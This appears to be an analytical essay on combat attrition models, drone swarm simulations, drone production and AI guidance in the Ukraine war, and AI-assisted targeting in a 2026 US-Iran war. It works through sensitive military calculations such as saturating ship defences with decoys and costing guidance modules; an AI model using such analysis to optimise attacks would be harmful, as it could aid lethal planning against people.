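Lanchester's equations suit gunfire, which is continuous and almost impossible to intercept. Anti-ship missiles arrive in bursts, and ships can shoot them down. In 1995 Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model for this kind of fight, known as the salvo model. The number of ships a fleet loses to one salvo is

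(accurate missiles fired − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

The result can't be less than zero or more than the number of ships in the fleet.

Suppose a fleet has ten ships, each able to intercept four missiles per salvo, and two hits disable a ship. The fleet can stop a salvo of 40 missiles without loss. If the enemy fires 50, ten get through and disable five ships. If it fires 60, which is 50% more than the fleet can stop, 20 get through and disable all ten.

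Damage also weakens the defence against the next salvo. After a salvo of 50, the five remaining ships can intercept only 20 missiles in total. A second salvo of 30 would disable them all, although the original fleet could have stopped it.

A defence of this kind can therefore work perfectly until shortly before it collapses. A fleet that has intercepted everything fired at it so far may be able to stop twice as many missiles, or only one more. Timing also matters. If the enemy fired its 60 missiles in three waves of 20, the fleet would stop them all, as long as it had enough interceptors. With only 12 interceptors per ship, it would run out after 120 missiles, and the next wave would hit undefended ships. The 2026 war with Iran made interceptor shortages a practical concern.

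Chance makes the collapse more gradual. If each interceptor works nine times in ten, about four missiles in a salvo of 40 get through and disable two ships. Decoys let an attacker saturate a defence more cheaply. If the enemy adds 20 decoys to 40 real missiles and the crews can't tell them apart, the 40 interceptions are split proportionally between the two. About 13 real missiles get through, enough to disable six or seven ships.

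### A simulation of fighting swarms

Lanchester's equations and the basic salvo model leave out movement. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fight in which movement matters. An attacking swarm flies towards a valuable target, such as a ship, and a defending swarm takes off from the target to meet it. Each drone shoots at the nearest enemy. Its chance of a kill depends on its rate of fire and falls with distance, and the simulation decides at random which drones die. The attackers steer around the defenders, while the defenders fly straight at the centre of the attacking swarm.

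In one run, 40 attackers met 40 defenders with identical weapons. Either of Lanchester's laws would predict a draw, but the attackers destroyed every defender and then the target. They won because a single steering rule made them spread out and fly around the defenders, who had to chase them from behind.

The researchers then varied the number of attackers from 50 to 100 and the number of defenders from 30 to 400, along with rates of fire and weapon ranges. The results followed a simple pattern. For each combination there is an effective number of attackers, and the defenders succeed only if they clearly outnumber it. A planner needs about twice as many defenders as

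A × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

The factor A falls as the defenders' range increases relative to the attackers'. When the defenders' range is more than about 0.6 times the attackers', A is roughly 5e^(−1.8r), where r is the defenders' range divided by the attackers'.

The simulation's exponent of 0.6 is closer to Lanchester's square law than to his linear law. The number of defenders needed would vary with the ratio of firing rates to the power of 0.5 under the square law and to the power of 1 under the linear law. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire reduces the number needed by only about a third, so adding drones helps more than making each one shoot faster.

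Clark and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose between designs. Suppose 50 attackers are coming, each with a fire rate of 1 and a range of 6. The defender can buy a drone with a fire rate of 2 and a range of 4, or one with a fire rate of 1 and a range of 6. By the formula, the defender needs about 99 of the fast-firing drones or about 83 of the long-range ones. The long-range drone is therefore the better purchase unless it costs over about 20 percent more than the fast-firing one.

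The formula stops working when the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a certain minimum. The effective number of attackers then rises at least tenfold, and in the worst cases a hundredfold or more. Fifty attackers would count as 500 or 5,000, and no realistic number of extra defenders would be enough. This is probably because the attackers keep a certain distance as they fly around, and defenders whose weapons don't reach that far rarely get a good shot. The researchers didn't vary that distance, so they can't say how the minimum range depends on it.

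All of these results come from computer simulations. Clark and colleagues describe testing their rules on real drones as a separate research question. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) explains why such tests are difficult. Researchers have flown small drones that herd an attacking swarm, but these flights don't show how often drones would destroy each other. If software in a laboratory picks which drones to switch off as "killed", the experiment only repeats the assumption it was supposed to test.

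### How well the laws fit recorded battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1945. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that the law matched the daily record of American strength fairly well. Stymfal (2022) notes that the square law then became the default way to approximate losses in large modern battles. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stymfal's analysis gave the square law a score of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

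But the linear law scored 0.90, and a third version, in which a side's losses depend on its own size, scored 0.94. Because three conflicting laws all fit this well, a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them. The record also covers only the American side.

Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, points out that testing Lanchester's laws requires daily figures for both armies, which are very rare. Two such data sets cover Germany's Ardennes offensive in the winter of 1944–45 and the Battle of Kursk. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used data from the entire campaign, including air sorties, and found that neither law fits. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that many versions of the equations fit about equally well. At Kursk, the rate at which each side destroyed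 the other also kept changing, possibly because of terrain and shifting tactics. Liang and colleagues re-estimated this rate each day from the latest figures, using both the ordinary square law and their own version, which borrows a principle from physics. They report that their version predicted each side's strength better. However, this method needs figures from the battle itself, so a government can't use it to decide what to buy beforehand.

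Bracken estimated the exponent from the data instead of fixing it at 1 or 2. MacKay reports that this gives very different exponents for different battles. D. S. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies that strength grows with numbers only to the power of about 0.7, in which case quality matters more than numbers. Some analysts use 1.5 as a compromise between the linear and square laws. The table applies each exponent to RAND's figures.

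| Strength grows with numbers to the power of | Cheap aircraft needed to match 300 that are nine times better | How much better a J-20 must be at equal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 900 | 22 times |
| 1.5 (compromise) | about 1,300 | 10 times |
| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 4.7 times |
| 0.7 (Hartley's fit) | about 6,900 | 3 times |

The last row probably exaggerates the problem for drones. Hartley's figure comes from past battles. In a large land battle, most soldiers are out of contact with the enemy at any given moment, and the larger side is often the attacker, which has to cross open ground. Aircraft can see and reach one another more easily. Lanchester meant his equations for air combat, and the Dupuy Institute notes that he did not think they applied to fighting on land. Nobody has a good two-sided record of a large battle between drones, so the exponent for one is a guess.

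Military planners often work with equally weak evidence. According to the Dupuy Institute, a 1958 US Army manual implies that attackers who outnumber defenders three to one lose a third as many people as the defenders, while a 1992 RAND rule implies that they lose three times as many. In 1991 Paul Davis of RAND and Donald Blumenthal wrote that the Pentagon's combat models rested on "a base of sand", and the Dupuy Institute argued in 2017 that the problem remained.

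### What the equations leave out

Range and surprise can overturn the RAND result almost by themselves. The cheaper force has 950 aircraft and needs 900 to draw, so the better force wins if its aircraft have longer-range missiles and shoot down 51 opponents before the rest can fire back. If each of the 300 better aircraft fires two missiles first and four in five hit, the cheaper force falls from 950 to 470, and the better force then wins with about 256 aircraft left.

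The square law also assumes that the whole force fights at the same time. If the 950 arrive in three equal groups, the better aircraft can defeat each group in turn and have about 238 left. MacKay's general rule is that splitting a force into parts that fight one after another divides its strength by the number of parts.

A country whose factories build 950 drones over three months, and which sends each month's output straight into battle, may lose to an enemy it would have beaten by waiting to use them all at once. Waiting is also risky, since the enemy can use the time to bomb the stockpile or develop a better aircraft.

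Even when all its aircraft are present, a large force may not be able to use its numbers. MacKay considers a small, advanced force surrounded by targets. Its aircraft always have a target, but most of the enemy's aircraft can't find one. In his equations for this case, by the time the 300 better aircraft are down to 150, the 950 cheap ones are down to about 230. The better side would then win the rest of the fight even under the square law. Stealth aircraft are designed to create this kind of situation. We don't know whether they would succeed against hundreds of drones with linked sensors, and the answer probably matters more than the exact lethality of either aircraft.

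Terrain has similar effects on the ground, where a valley or a few intact bridges can limit how many vehicles fight at once. The equations also leave out morale. In them, fighting continues until one side has nothing left, but soldiers usually retreat or surrender much earlier. Drones don't panic, so in this respect the equations may describe them better than they describe infantry, although a commander can still decide to stop sending them.

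### What autonomy changes

Autonomy can raise the hit rate, for instance through terminal guidance. For aircraft that survive to fire again, the hit rate is part of r, so quadrupling it does as much good as doubling numbers. One-way drones are used up in the attack, so quadrupling their hit rate is worth as much as quadrupling production. A hundred drones score 20 hits at a 20 percent hit rate and 80 hits at 80 percent. Whether a guidance module justifies its price can therefore be calculated from hit rates and prices, and some of the figures are available from the war in Ukraine.

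Removing the pilot also lowers the cost of each aircraft. It eliminates the ejection seat, life support and cockpit, which add weight and expense, according to ScienceBlog's account of the RAND report. Autonomous aircraft also need no training flights, so an air force could store them for years and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles. The report warns against adding costly sensors and other equipment to each aircraft, which would cancel the savings.

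The number of trained operators limits how many weapons an army can have in the air at once. Suppose an army has 1,200 drone operators and each drone in flight needs four of them. It can fly 300 drones at a time, however many it has in storage. If software lets one operator fly each drone, it can fly 1,200. This multiplies the army's fighting strength by four under the linear law and by sixteen under the square law, but only if factories can keep replacing the drones, which the army now loses more quickly.

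CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes a US Air Force plan for thousands of autonomous aircraft that would fly under the command of pilots in crewed fighters. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force under the square law is its average quality multiplied by the square of its total number. Separately, 100 fighters of quality 9 have a strength of 90,000, and 200 drones of quality 1 have a strength of 40,000. Together they have a strength of 330,000, since the drones draw fire that would otherwise hit the fighters. This works only if the enemy can't tell them apart, because otherwise it would shoot at the fighters first.

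Coordination affects how much an advantage in numbers helps. If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random, they hit only six or seven different targets on average, because some choose the same target. If they divide the targets between them, they can hit all ten. Coordination also lets drones arrive together, which an attacker needs to saturate a defence.

Clark and colleagues measured the value of communication in another simulation, in which underwater drones search an area and some are lost. Each drone covers its own strip. If the drones can't communicate, a lost drone's results are lost too, and its strip goes unfinished. In one example, coverage fell to 66 percent. If neighbours exchange data when they come close, the survivors keep the results and divide up the remaining work. No single number of extra drones made up for the lack of communication in every case.

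Drones usually communicate with one another by radio or sound, which an enemy can jam. Drones that lose contact may still each find a target, but they will duplicate attacks and arrive at different times. A large swarm would then lose much of the advantage that the square law predicts for larger forces.

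## What has the war in Ukraine shown about drone numbers and drone autonomy?

For one-way drones, a higher hit rate is worth as much as higher output, and Russia and Ukraine have tried to raise both since 2022. Their factories have increased output several times over, while software has taken over only parts of the pilot's job.

### How many drones each side makes

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, usually small quadcopters that carry an explosive and fly once. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024 and forecast more than 4.5 million for 2025. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that output had reached 10 million a year and that the target was 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

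Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in November that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026). According to Ukrainian figures in the same article, Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, about 3 million more than the year before.

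| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2.2 million, all types | more than 1.5 million, all types (Putin's figure) |
| 2025 | more than 4.5 million, all types (forecast) | about 4 million FPV drones |
| 2026 | 8–9 million FPV drones | 7.3 million FPV drones (planned) |

Outsiders can't check any of these numbers, and the people who publish them have reasons to choose high ones. Ukraine wants allies to fund its factories and to worry about Russia's. Reports also mix up different quantities. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) gives figures for deliveries to the ministry, not production. These were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025, a rise of about 270 percent. A Russian deputy defence minister said in July that deliveries to the army had more than doubled, according to *Supply of Drones to Russian Army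 More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Still, it is fairly clear that both countries make several million drones a year and that neither has pulled far ahead.

In the spring of 2023, RUSI analysts estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, or some 330 a day. Firsov's estimate for 2026 comes to about 23,000 new FPV drones a day, and the Russian plan to 20,000. Daily use is probably not far below those figures, because the enemy may have learned to jam the radio of a drone stored for six months.

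Artillery production looks small beside these figures. In early 2024 NATO estimated that Russia was making about 3 million shells a year and that the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. But shells and drones are not equivalent. A common artillery shell has much more explosive power than a small drone, and a battery can fire dozens of shells within minutes, while a drone can chase a single soldier into a trench.

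By 2025, estimates usually attributed 70 or 80 percent of casualties to drones. In September 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). A strike can hit an empty dugout, so this doesn't mean that drones cause 95 percent of casualties. Drones also film their own attacks, which makes their results easier to count than those of a mortar.

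The two sides are close in long-range drone numbers too. Katola (2026) reports in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* that Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's order for 2026 at more than 100,000 and regards it as an attempt to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. That is consistent with Zelensky's count of about 1,960 drones launched at Ukrainian cities in one week around the start of December, a rate of 102,000 a year. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day, or 110,000 a year, and plans to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

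### Jamming and the ways around it

A jammer drowns out a drone's radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Pilots moved to other frequencies, and jammers followed them.

For a long time both armies accepted their drone losses. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, found that they bought more cheap drones instead of protecting each one, because protection would have raised the price noticeably. An army can sensibly accept losing most of its drones if they are cheap and it has people to fly them.

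Some drones use a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio link. The drone unwinds a very thin glass thread from a spool it carries, and video and commands travel along the thread, so an enemy has no radio signal to jam or trace. Russia was the first to use these drones in large numbers, in 2024, and Ukraine soon copied them. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine now fly this way. But the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosive or battery, the thread can snag or break, and the length of the cable limits the drone's range. Defenders have resorted to physical obstacles, such as nets over roads, which work however the drone is controlled.

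Terminal guidance depends heavily on how early the software can lock on. CSIS reports that the distance at which onboard software recognises a target has grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in good conditions. Russian portable jammers reach 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on at 300 metres may already have lost contact with its pilot, but at 1 kilometre it is still well outside their range.

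The same idea works against other drones. *The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026) describes Ukrainian interceptors whose optical modules cost less than a smartphone. Once the module has a Russian drone in view, it cuts the radio link and flies the interceptor into the drone. One charity that buys interceptors for the army puts their price at under $2,000 each.

Steckler explains that visual navigation, used for the longer flight out, works best on aircraft that fly high and can compare the ground with plentiful satellite images. An FPV drone flying just above a tree line has no comparable set of reference images. Fog and smoke make matching harder, as does shelling that has changed the landscape since the images were taken.

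Once software aims the drones, the enemy has a reason to deceive it. Both armies put out inflatable and plywood decoys, build fake bunkers, lay smoke and hide soldiers under cloaks that mask their heat. CSIS found that good recognition software could identify some decoys that fool people, as long as engineers kept retraining it.

### What drones do without a pilot, and what they do not

Drones in Ukraine now use target recognition and terminal guidance, and some can navigate without satellites. Some reusable models can fly a whole route on their own, from take-off to landing. Steckler points out that none of this is new in principle, since American missiles and aircraft have had target recognition and terminal guidance for decades. The difference now is the price. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300 a drone.

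People still choose the targets. In early 2025 CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield, and in August 2026 Steckler wrote that every unmanned system in the war needed at least one human pilot and often a crew. AI struggles most to judge context. A model trained on pictures of tanks can find a tank, but it may not be able to tell whether the tank is already destroyed or which side it belongs to. Models that can also reason in language might do better, but they run too slowly on the small processors a drone can carry. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said in August 2025 that the army used AI almost everywhere but had to allow for its mistakes.

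Drone swarms remain immature. CNAS described Russian and Ukrainian drones in 2024 as working in "stacks", in which several operators coordinate their separate drones through software or by talking to each other. A year later, CSIS found only small experiments with real swarms. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated", even though the company sells technology that would benefit from the hype.

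An attack without infantry can still need many human operators. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no soldiers on foot. The ground robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, and those still working drove back to Ukrainian lines. Soldiers steered every robot and drone remotely, out of the line of fire.

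### What a guidance module is worth

CSIS reported that AI-assisted navigation raises a drone's success rate from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Steckler interprets this as the share of drones that reach the target. On that reading, the midpoints of the two ranges imply that about 15 percent of drones arrive without AI-assisted navigation and 75 percent arrive with it.

If 75% of drones arrive with guidance and 15% arrive without it, an army that launches 100,000 guided drones would have 75,000 arrive. It would need to launch 500,000 drones without guidance to get the same number through.

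Whether guidance also saves money depends on the price of the drone. If an unguided drone costs c dollars, each arrival costs c ÷ 0.15. With a $300 module, each arrival costs (c + 300) ÷ 0.75. The two are equal when

c ÷ 0.15 = (c + 300) ÷ 0.75

Multiplying both sides by 0.75 gives 5c = c + 300, so c = 75. The guidance module therefore lowers the cost per arrival for any drone that costs more than $75. A working FPV drone costs several times that. For a $500 drone, each arrival costs about $3,333 without the module and $1,067 with it.

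The result doesn't depend much on the exact rates. With the least favourable ends of the two ranges, 20 and 70 percent, the break-even price rises to $120. With the most favourable, 10 and 80 percent, it falls to about $43. CSIS also says that guidance makes strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which is slightly inconsistent with going from 15 to 75 percent, a factor of five. At three times, the break-even price would be $150, still below the price of any serious strike drone.

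Even so, the army did not put a module on every drone at once. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of that year's output. One reason is that the modules were new and factories had to learn to make them. Another is probably that the 75 percent figure overstates how well the modules work.

CSIS drew the rates from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who sell the modules, not from a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against the same targets. If units saved guided drones for clear weather and for vehicles in the open, the comparison would overstate how much the module helps.

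A guided drone that reaches its target also may not destroy it. CSIS says that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. That may be enough against a truck, but a drone that strikes a tank's thick front armour achieves little. CNAS noted that a skilled pilot aims for a tank's weak spots, and that even a good hit more often disables the tank than destroys it, leaving artillery or another drone to destroy it.

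At Firsov's rate, Ukraine makes about 700,000 FPV drones a month. Its general staff estimated Russian losses in November 2026 at 68,104 killed or seriously wounded. That is roughly ten drones per casualty, even if FPV drones had caused every casualty. The true number must be higher because other weapons caused some of them, although many drones target vehicles, guns and supplies instead of people.

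Countermeasures reduce the arrival rate of guided drones over time, but the guidance module can still be worth buying at a lower rate. It raises the price of a $500 drone by 60 percent, so it is worth buying as long as the guided arrival rate stays above 24 percent, which is 1.6 times the unguided rate of 15 percent. If the enemy's decoys and smoke cut the guided rate from 75 to 40 percent, the module would still be worth its price. Its advantage also shrinks if ordinary drones improve. If fibre-optic drones arrive half the time and cost $300 more than radio ones, for example, guided drones provide only 50 percent more arrivals for the same money.

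Guidance saves labor as well as money. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Divided among them, 8.5 million FPV drones would come to 170 per pilot a year, or about one every two days. That ratio understates the need for people, because a strike takes three to six of them, many pilots fly reconnaissance, and both armies hunt each other's crews. Skill is scarcer than headcount, because steering a fast drone into a moving vehicle by hand takes long practice. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the guided versions in half an hour to a day.

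Using fewer, guided drones can save a lot of labour. Suppose a crew of four flies ten drones a day. At that rate, launching 500,000 unguided drones takes 200,000 person-days, while launching 100,000 guided ones takes 40,000. For an army short of soldiers, this saving may matter more than the price.

### Copying each other

Neither side has kept an advantage in drones for long. Ukraine pioneered the FPV drone as a weapon, and by the summer of 2023 Russia was using it against Ukraine's counteroffensive. Russia was the first to use drones controlled by fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine copied them. CNAS attributed this copying to the drones' parts, many of which anyone can buy on the civilian market. Russia had better military drones from the beginning. Ukrainian troops sometimes didn't shoot down its Orlan-10 and ZALA surveillance drones because they knew Russia would replace them.

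Russia's strength has been settling on a few designs and ordering them in bulk, more than inventing new ones. If Ukrainian figures are right, Russian FPV drone output rose from about a million in 2024 to 4 million and then towards 7 million.

Software might be harder to copy than hardware. CSIS reports that engineers can reproduce a captured drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption slows attempts to extract its software. How long this delay lasts is unclear. Both sides have used drones with processors from the American company Nvidia, and Russia buys these processors through middlemen.

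Russia and Ukraine can each make millions of drones, but both rely on Chinese parts. Kaluderovic puts China's share of the critical technology in Russian drones at about 80 percent. Ukraine has also depended on Chinese motors, cameras and electronics. China has treated the two countries differently, and Ukraine has had to work around a Chinese ban on selling it key components.

### The front in late 2026

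In 2025 Russia took more than 5,600 square kilometres, or 0.94 percent of Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian army makes biggest territorial gains in 2025* (2026). That was about 470 square kilometres a month, and more than in the previous two years combined. By the autumn of 2026 the advance had nearly stopped. In October, Russian forces took or consolidated about 140 square kilometres and lost 167, according to Institute for the Study of War figures reported in Pervak's *Війська РФ втрачають позиції на полі бою другий місяць поспіль*. On 1 November the institute judged that Russia had lost the initiative in the theatre as a whole, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

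Two counts of territory gained and lost in November disagree about which side gained ground overall, but both show very little change. The institute's count, reported in an Al Jazeera article that Dominican Republic Post reprinted as *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), puts Russia ahead by less than 20 square kilometres. In that count, Russian troops entered 232 square kilometres, often without controlling them, while Ukraine cleared or took back 214. Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometres and that Russia lost ground for the fourth month that year.

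It is too early to call this a Ukrainian victory. According to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), an analyst's newsletter, Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength. But in the last week of November Ukraine gained no ground and Russia captured ground in several places. Russian missiles and drones also hit the bridges across the Dnipro in Kyiv and killed dozens of civilians in the first days of December.

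Drones have shaped how infantry fights. Firsov says that Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 soldiers at the start of the war and now have two to four. These small groups try to slip between Ukrainian positions and gather behind them. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, said in Al Jazeera that the method was working less well because Ukrainian troops had become better at finding infiltrators and Russia had fewer soldiers to send.

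### Biddle's case that drones have changed less than claimed

Biddle applied the theory of force employment to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches* (Foreign Affairs, August 2023) and argued that losses there were heavy but not unusual by the standards of earlier wars. Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of that year, and armies kept using tanks. Results in Ukraine also varied widely while the weapons stayed much the same. Ukraine broke through a thin Russian line near Kharkiv in September 2022, then failed the next summer against deep, mined defences in the south. Biddle thought the defenders' preparation explained the difference better than drones did.

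A CNAS study reached a similar conclusion six months later. It found that drones mattered most for watching the enemy and directing artillery, that small drones could not match the power of an artillery barrage, and that the change drones had brought was "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

Several of those observations are now out of date. Biddle wrote before Ukraine announced its plan to make a million drones, and it now makes more than that every two months. Drones used to help the artillery, but now cause most casualties themselves. In *The Dawn of Automated Warfare*, Greg Grant and Eric Schmidt argue that fights between drones are now a central part of the war. Schmidt, the former head of Google, has companies that supply drones to Ukraine. Drones built only to shoot down other drones were hardly used in 2023.

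The core of Biddle's argument has held up better. Soldiers have responded to drones by spreading out and hiding, as the theory would predict. The theory would also predict that an army dispersed into groups of three will struggle to take ground quickly, since groups that small cannot hold a town. Drones have made it more dangerous to cross open ground and extended the danger many kilometres behind the front. Whether to call this a revolution is partly a matter of taste, but drones have not given either side a way to break through a prepared defence.

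Drone surveillance raises an objection that is harder for Biddle to answer. In earlier wars, a well-trained army could mass its forces for a breakthrough if it hid them until the last moment and suppressed the defenders' guns. With drones overhead day and night, it isn't obvious that any army could do this now. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has trained to the standard Biddle has in mind, so the war can't show whether a better-trained army could.

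### Production and manpower, or faster adaptation

On one reading, late 2026 is a case of attrition, in which Ukraine has enough drones over the front to kill and wound Russian soldiers faster than Russia can recruit them. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, a strongly pro-Ukrainian newsletter, cite the economist Janis Kluge's estimate that about 263,000 people signed Russian military contracts in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly 29,000 a month. Russia had 68,104 casualties in November. Even if half of them returned to their units, Russia would have permanently lost about 34,000 soldiers that month, more than it recruited in an average month.

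The casualty figure comes from Ukraine, and Al Jazeera could not verify it. If permanent losses were actually a quarter lower, Russian recruitment would have covered them. The comparison also leaves out Ukraine's losses and recruitment, which matter especially because its population is much smaller than Russia's.

Foreign money also funds part of Ukraine's drone production. Ukraine's defence ministry credited both its partners and its own industry for the rise in deliveries. The European Union paid out €1.2 billion for drones and missiles on 7 October alone, and Ukraine had yet to draw on €15.4 billion of the defence support available to it for 2026. Without its allies, a country of Ukraine's size probably could not keep up with Russia in drones.

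A competing explanation is that Ukraine survived because it learned faster. Kaluderovic compares the war to software development, in which a technique that works on Monday may fail by Friday and work again in a new version the week after. An army that shortens this cycle has working drones more of the time. Mashovets's account of the infiltration tactics fits this explanation. Ukrainian troops got better at finding small groups, and the tactic lost much of its value.

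The timing does not fit well with a strong version of the view that autonomy gives the advantage. Ukraine led in AI guidance in 2024 and 2025, yet 2025 was Russia's best year on the ground since 2022. The front stalled in the year when Ukraine's drone deliveries rose to almost 3.7 times their earlier level, while Russia's, by its own account, slightly more than doubled. This fits better with the view that production gives the advantage, but both armies changed many other things at the same time, and we cannot separate the causes from one war.

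Adaptation also seems to depend on large-scale production. A new frequency or a better lock-on helps little if only half a percent of drones have it, and the enemy will probably copy it before factories can fit it to the rest. Conversely, if a country makes 7 million drones with last year's radio, all of them may be vulnerable to jamming. Ukraine raised its output about fourfold between 2024 and 2026, and the module could raise the rate up to a further fivefold, but only on drones that carry it.

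Russia has a large reserve of men it could call up. Vladimir Putin ordered a partial mobilisation in September 2022, after Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv, and could order another. In an October 2026 survey by the Levada Center, a Russian pollster, 57 percent of respondents feared a general mobilisation. A new call-up would send far more Russian infantry to the front, and Ukraine would need more drones and crews to keep inflicting losses faster than Russia replaced them.

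## What did AI targeting and cheap drones achieve in the 2026 war with Iran?

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps individual drones reach their targets. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used AI mainly to find targets and plan strikes. Iran fought back with ballistic missiles and cheap one-way drones.

### The course of the war

The United States and Israel said they aimed to change Iran's regime and target its nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son now leads the country. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. A ceasefire began on 8 April, after 38 days, and about a week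 later the United States blockaded Iran's ports.

In June the two sides signed a memorandum. According to the Washington Examiner's *Here's what has happened between the US and Iran*, its terms included reopening the strait, $300 billion to rebuild Iran and an Iranian pledge not to build nuclear weapons. *The US and Iran have blown past red lines* (Krauss, 2026) describes how the agreement collapsed. A week after the signing, an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship on a route outside Iran's control. The United States bombed Iranian launch sites, Iran attacked Gulf states in return, and by July the war had resumed.

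The fighting has since eased. In early December the American blockade was still in place and had turned back 163 ships, and Iran claimed that tankers were striking its mines, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Peace talks had stalled.

### How Maven works

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to find targets in drone video that nobody had time to watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the current version, which combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar signals and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets, and an analyst checks them. The software then ranks the aircraft or units that could attack by distance, time and fuel. An officer picks one, orders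 the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff previously copied this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems.

Maven is therefore orchestration software like the systems described earlier, because it coordinates a force instead of steering a weapon. Language models, added later, let analysts ask questions in plain English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for this. Anthropic then refused to drop its contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude.

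The best-known measure of Maven's speed comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which worked on Maven's image models. Steckler reports the official's claim that staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, and that image recognition raised this to 1,000 and Claude to 5,000. CSIS also cites an exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

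These figures count targets processed, not targets struck. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If the official is right, Maven could supply targets almost 15 times as fast as American forces struck them on average. After the opening days, the supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets probably limited the campaign more than the speed of analysis did.

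The average pace of strikes was not new either. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calculates that Israel struck about 478 targets a day in the first weeks of its 2023 war in Gaza. The start of the Iran war stood out because the United States and Israel together hit targets at more than twice that rate for four days.

Maven also used a lot of computing power. Its daily use at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). That is as much as 80,000 heavy users of a commercial chatbot use. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the adversary was no longer the biggest worry and asked, "can we keep up?"

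### What the strikes achieved

The American government considers the campaign a clear military success. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's count of targets, which includes more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. American officials say the strikes also destroyed Iran's navy. In mid-March, the Institute for the Study of War concluded in *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) that the strikes had reduced Iran's ability to retaliate, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that missile and drone attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 percent.

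The fall in launches was real and important. The United Arab Emirates, which Iran attacked more than any other Gulf state, reported 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days. By mid-March its total was 327, so launches after those two days averaged about ten a day.

The drop in Iranian missile launches doesn't show how many missiles the bombing destroyed, because Iran may have been saving them. Binnie (2026) noted in *Iran conflict 2026* that missile launches at the Emirates had not visibly fallen since the third day. If bombing had steadily destroyed launchers, the rate should have kept falling.

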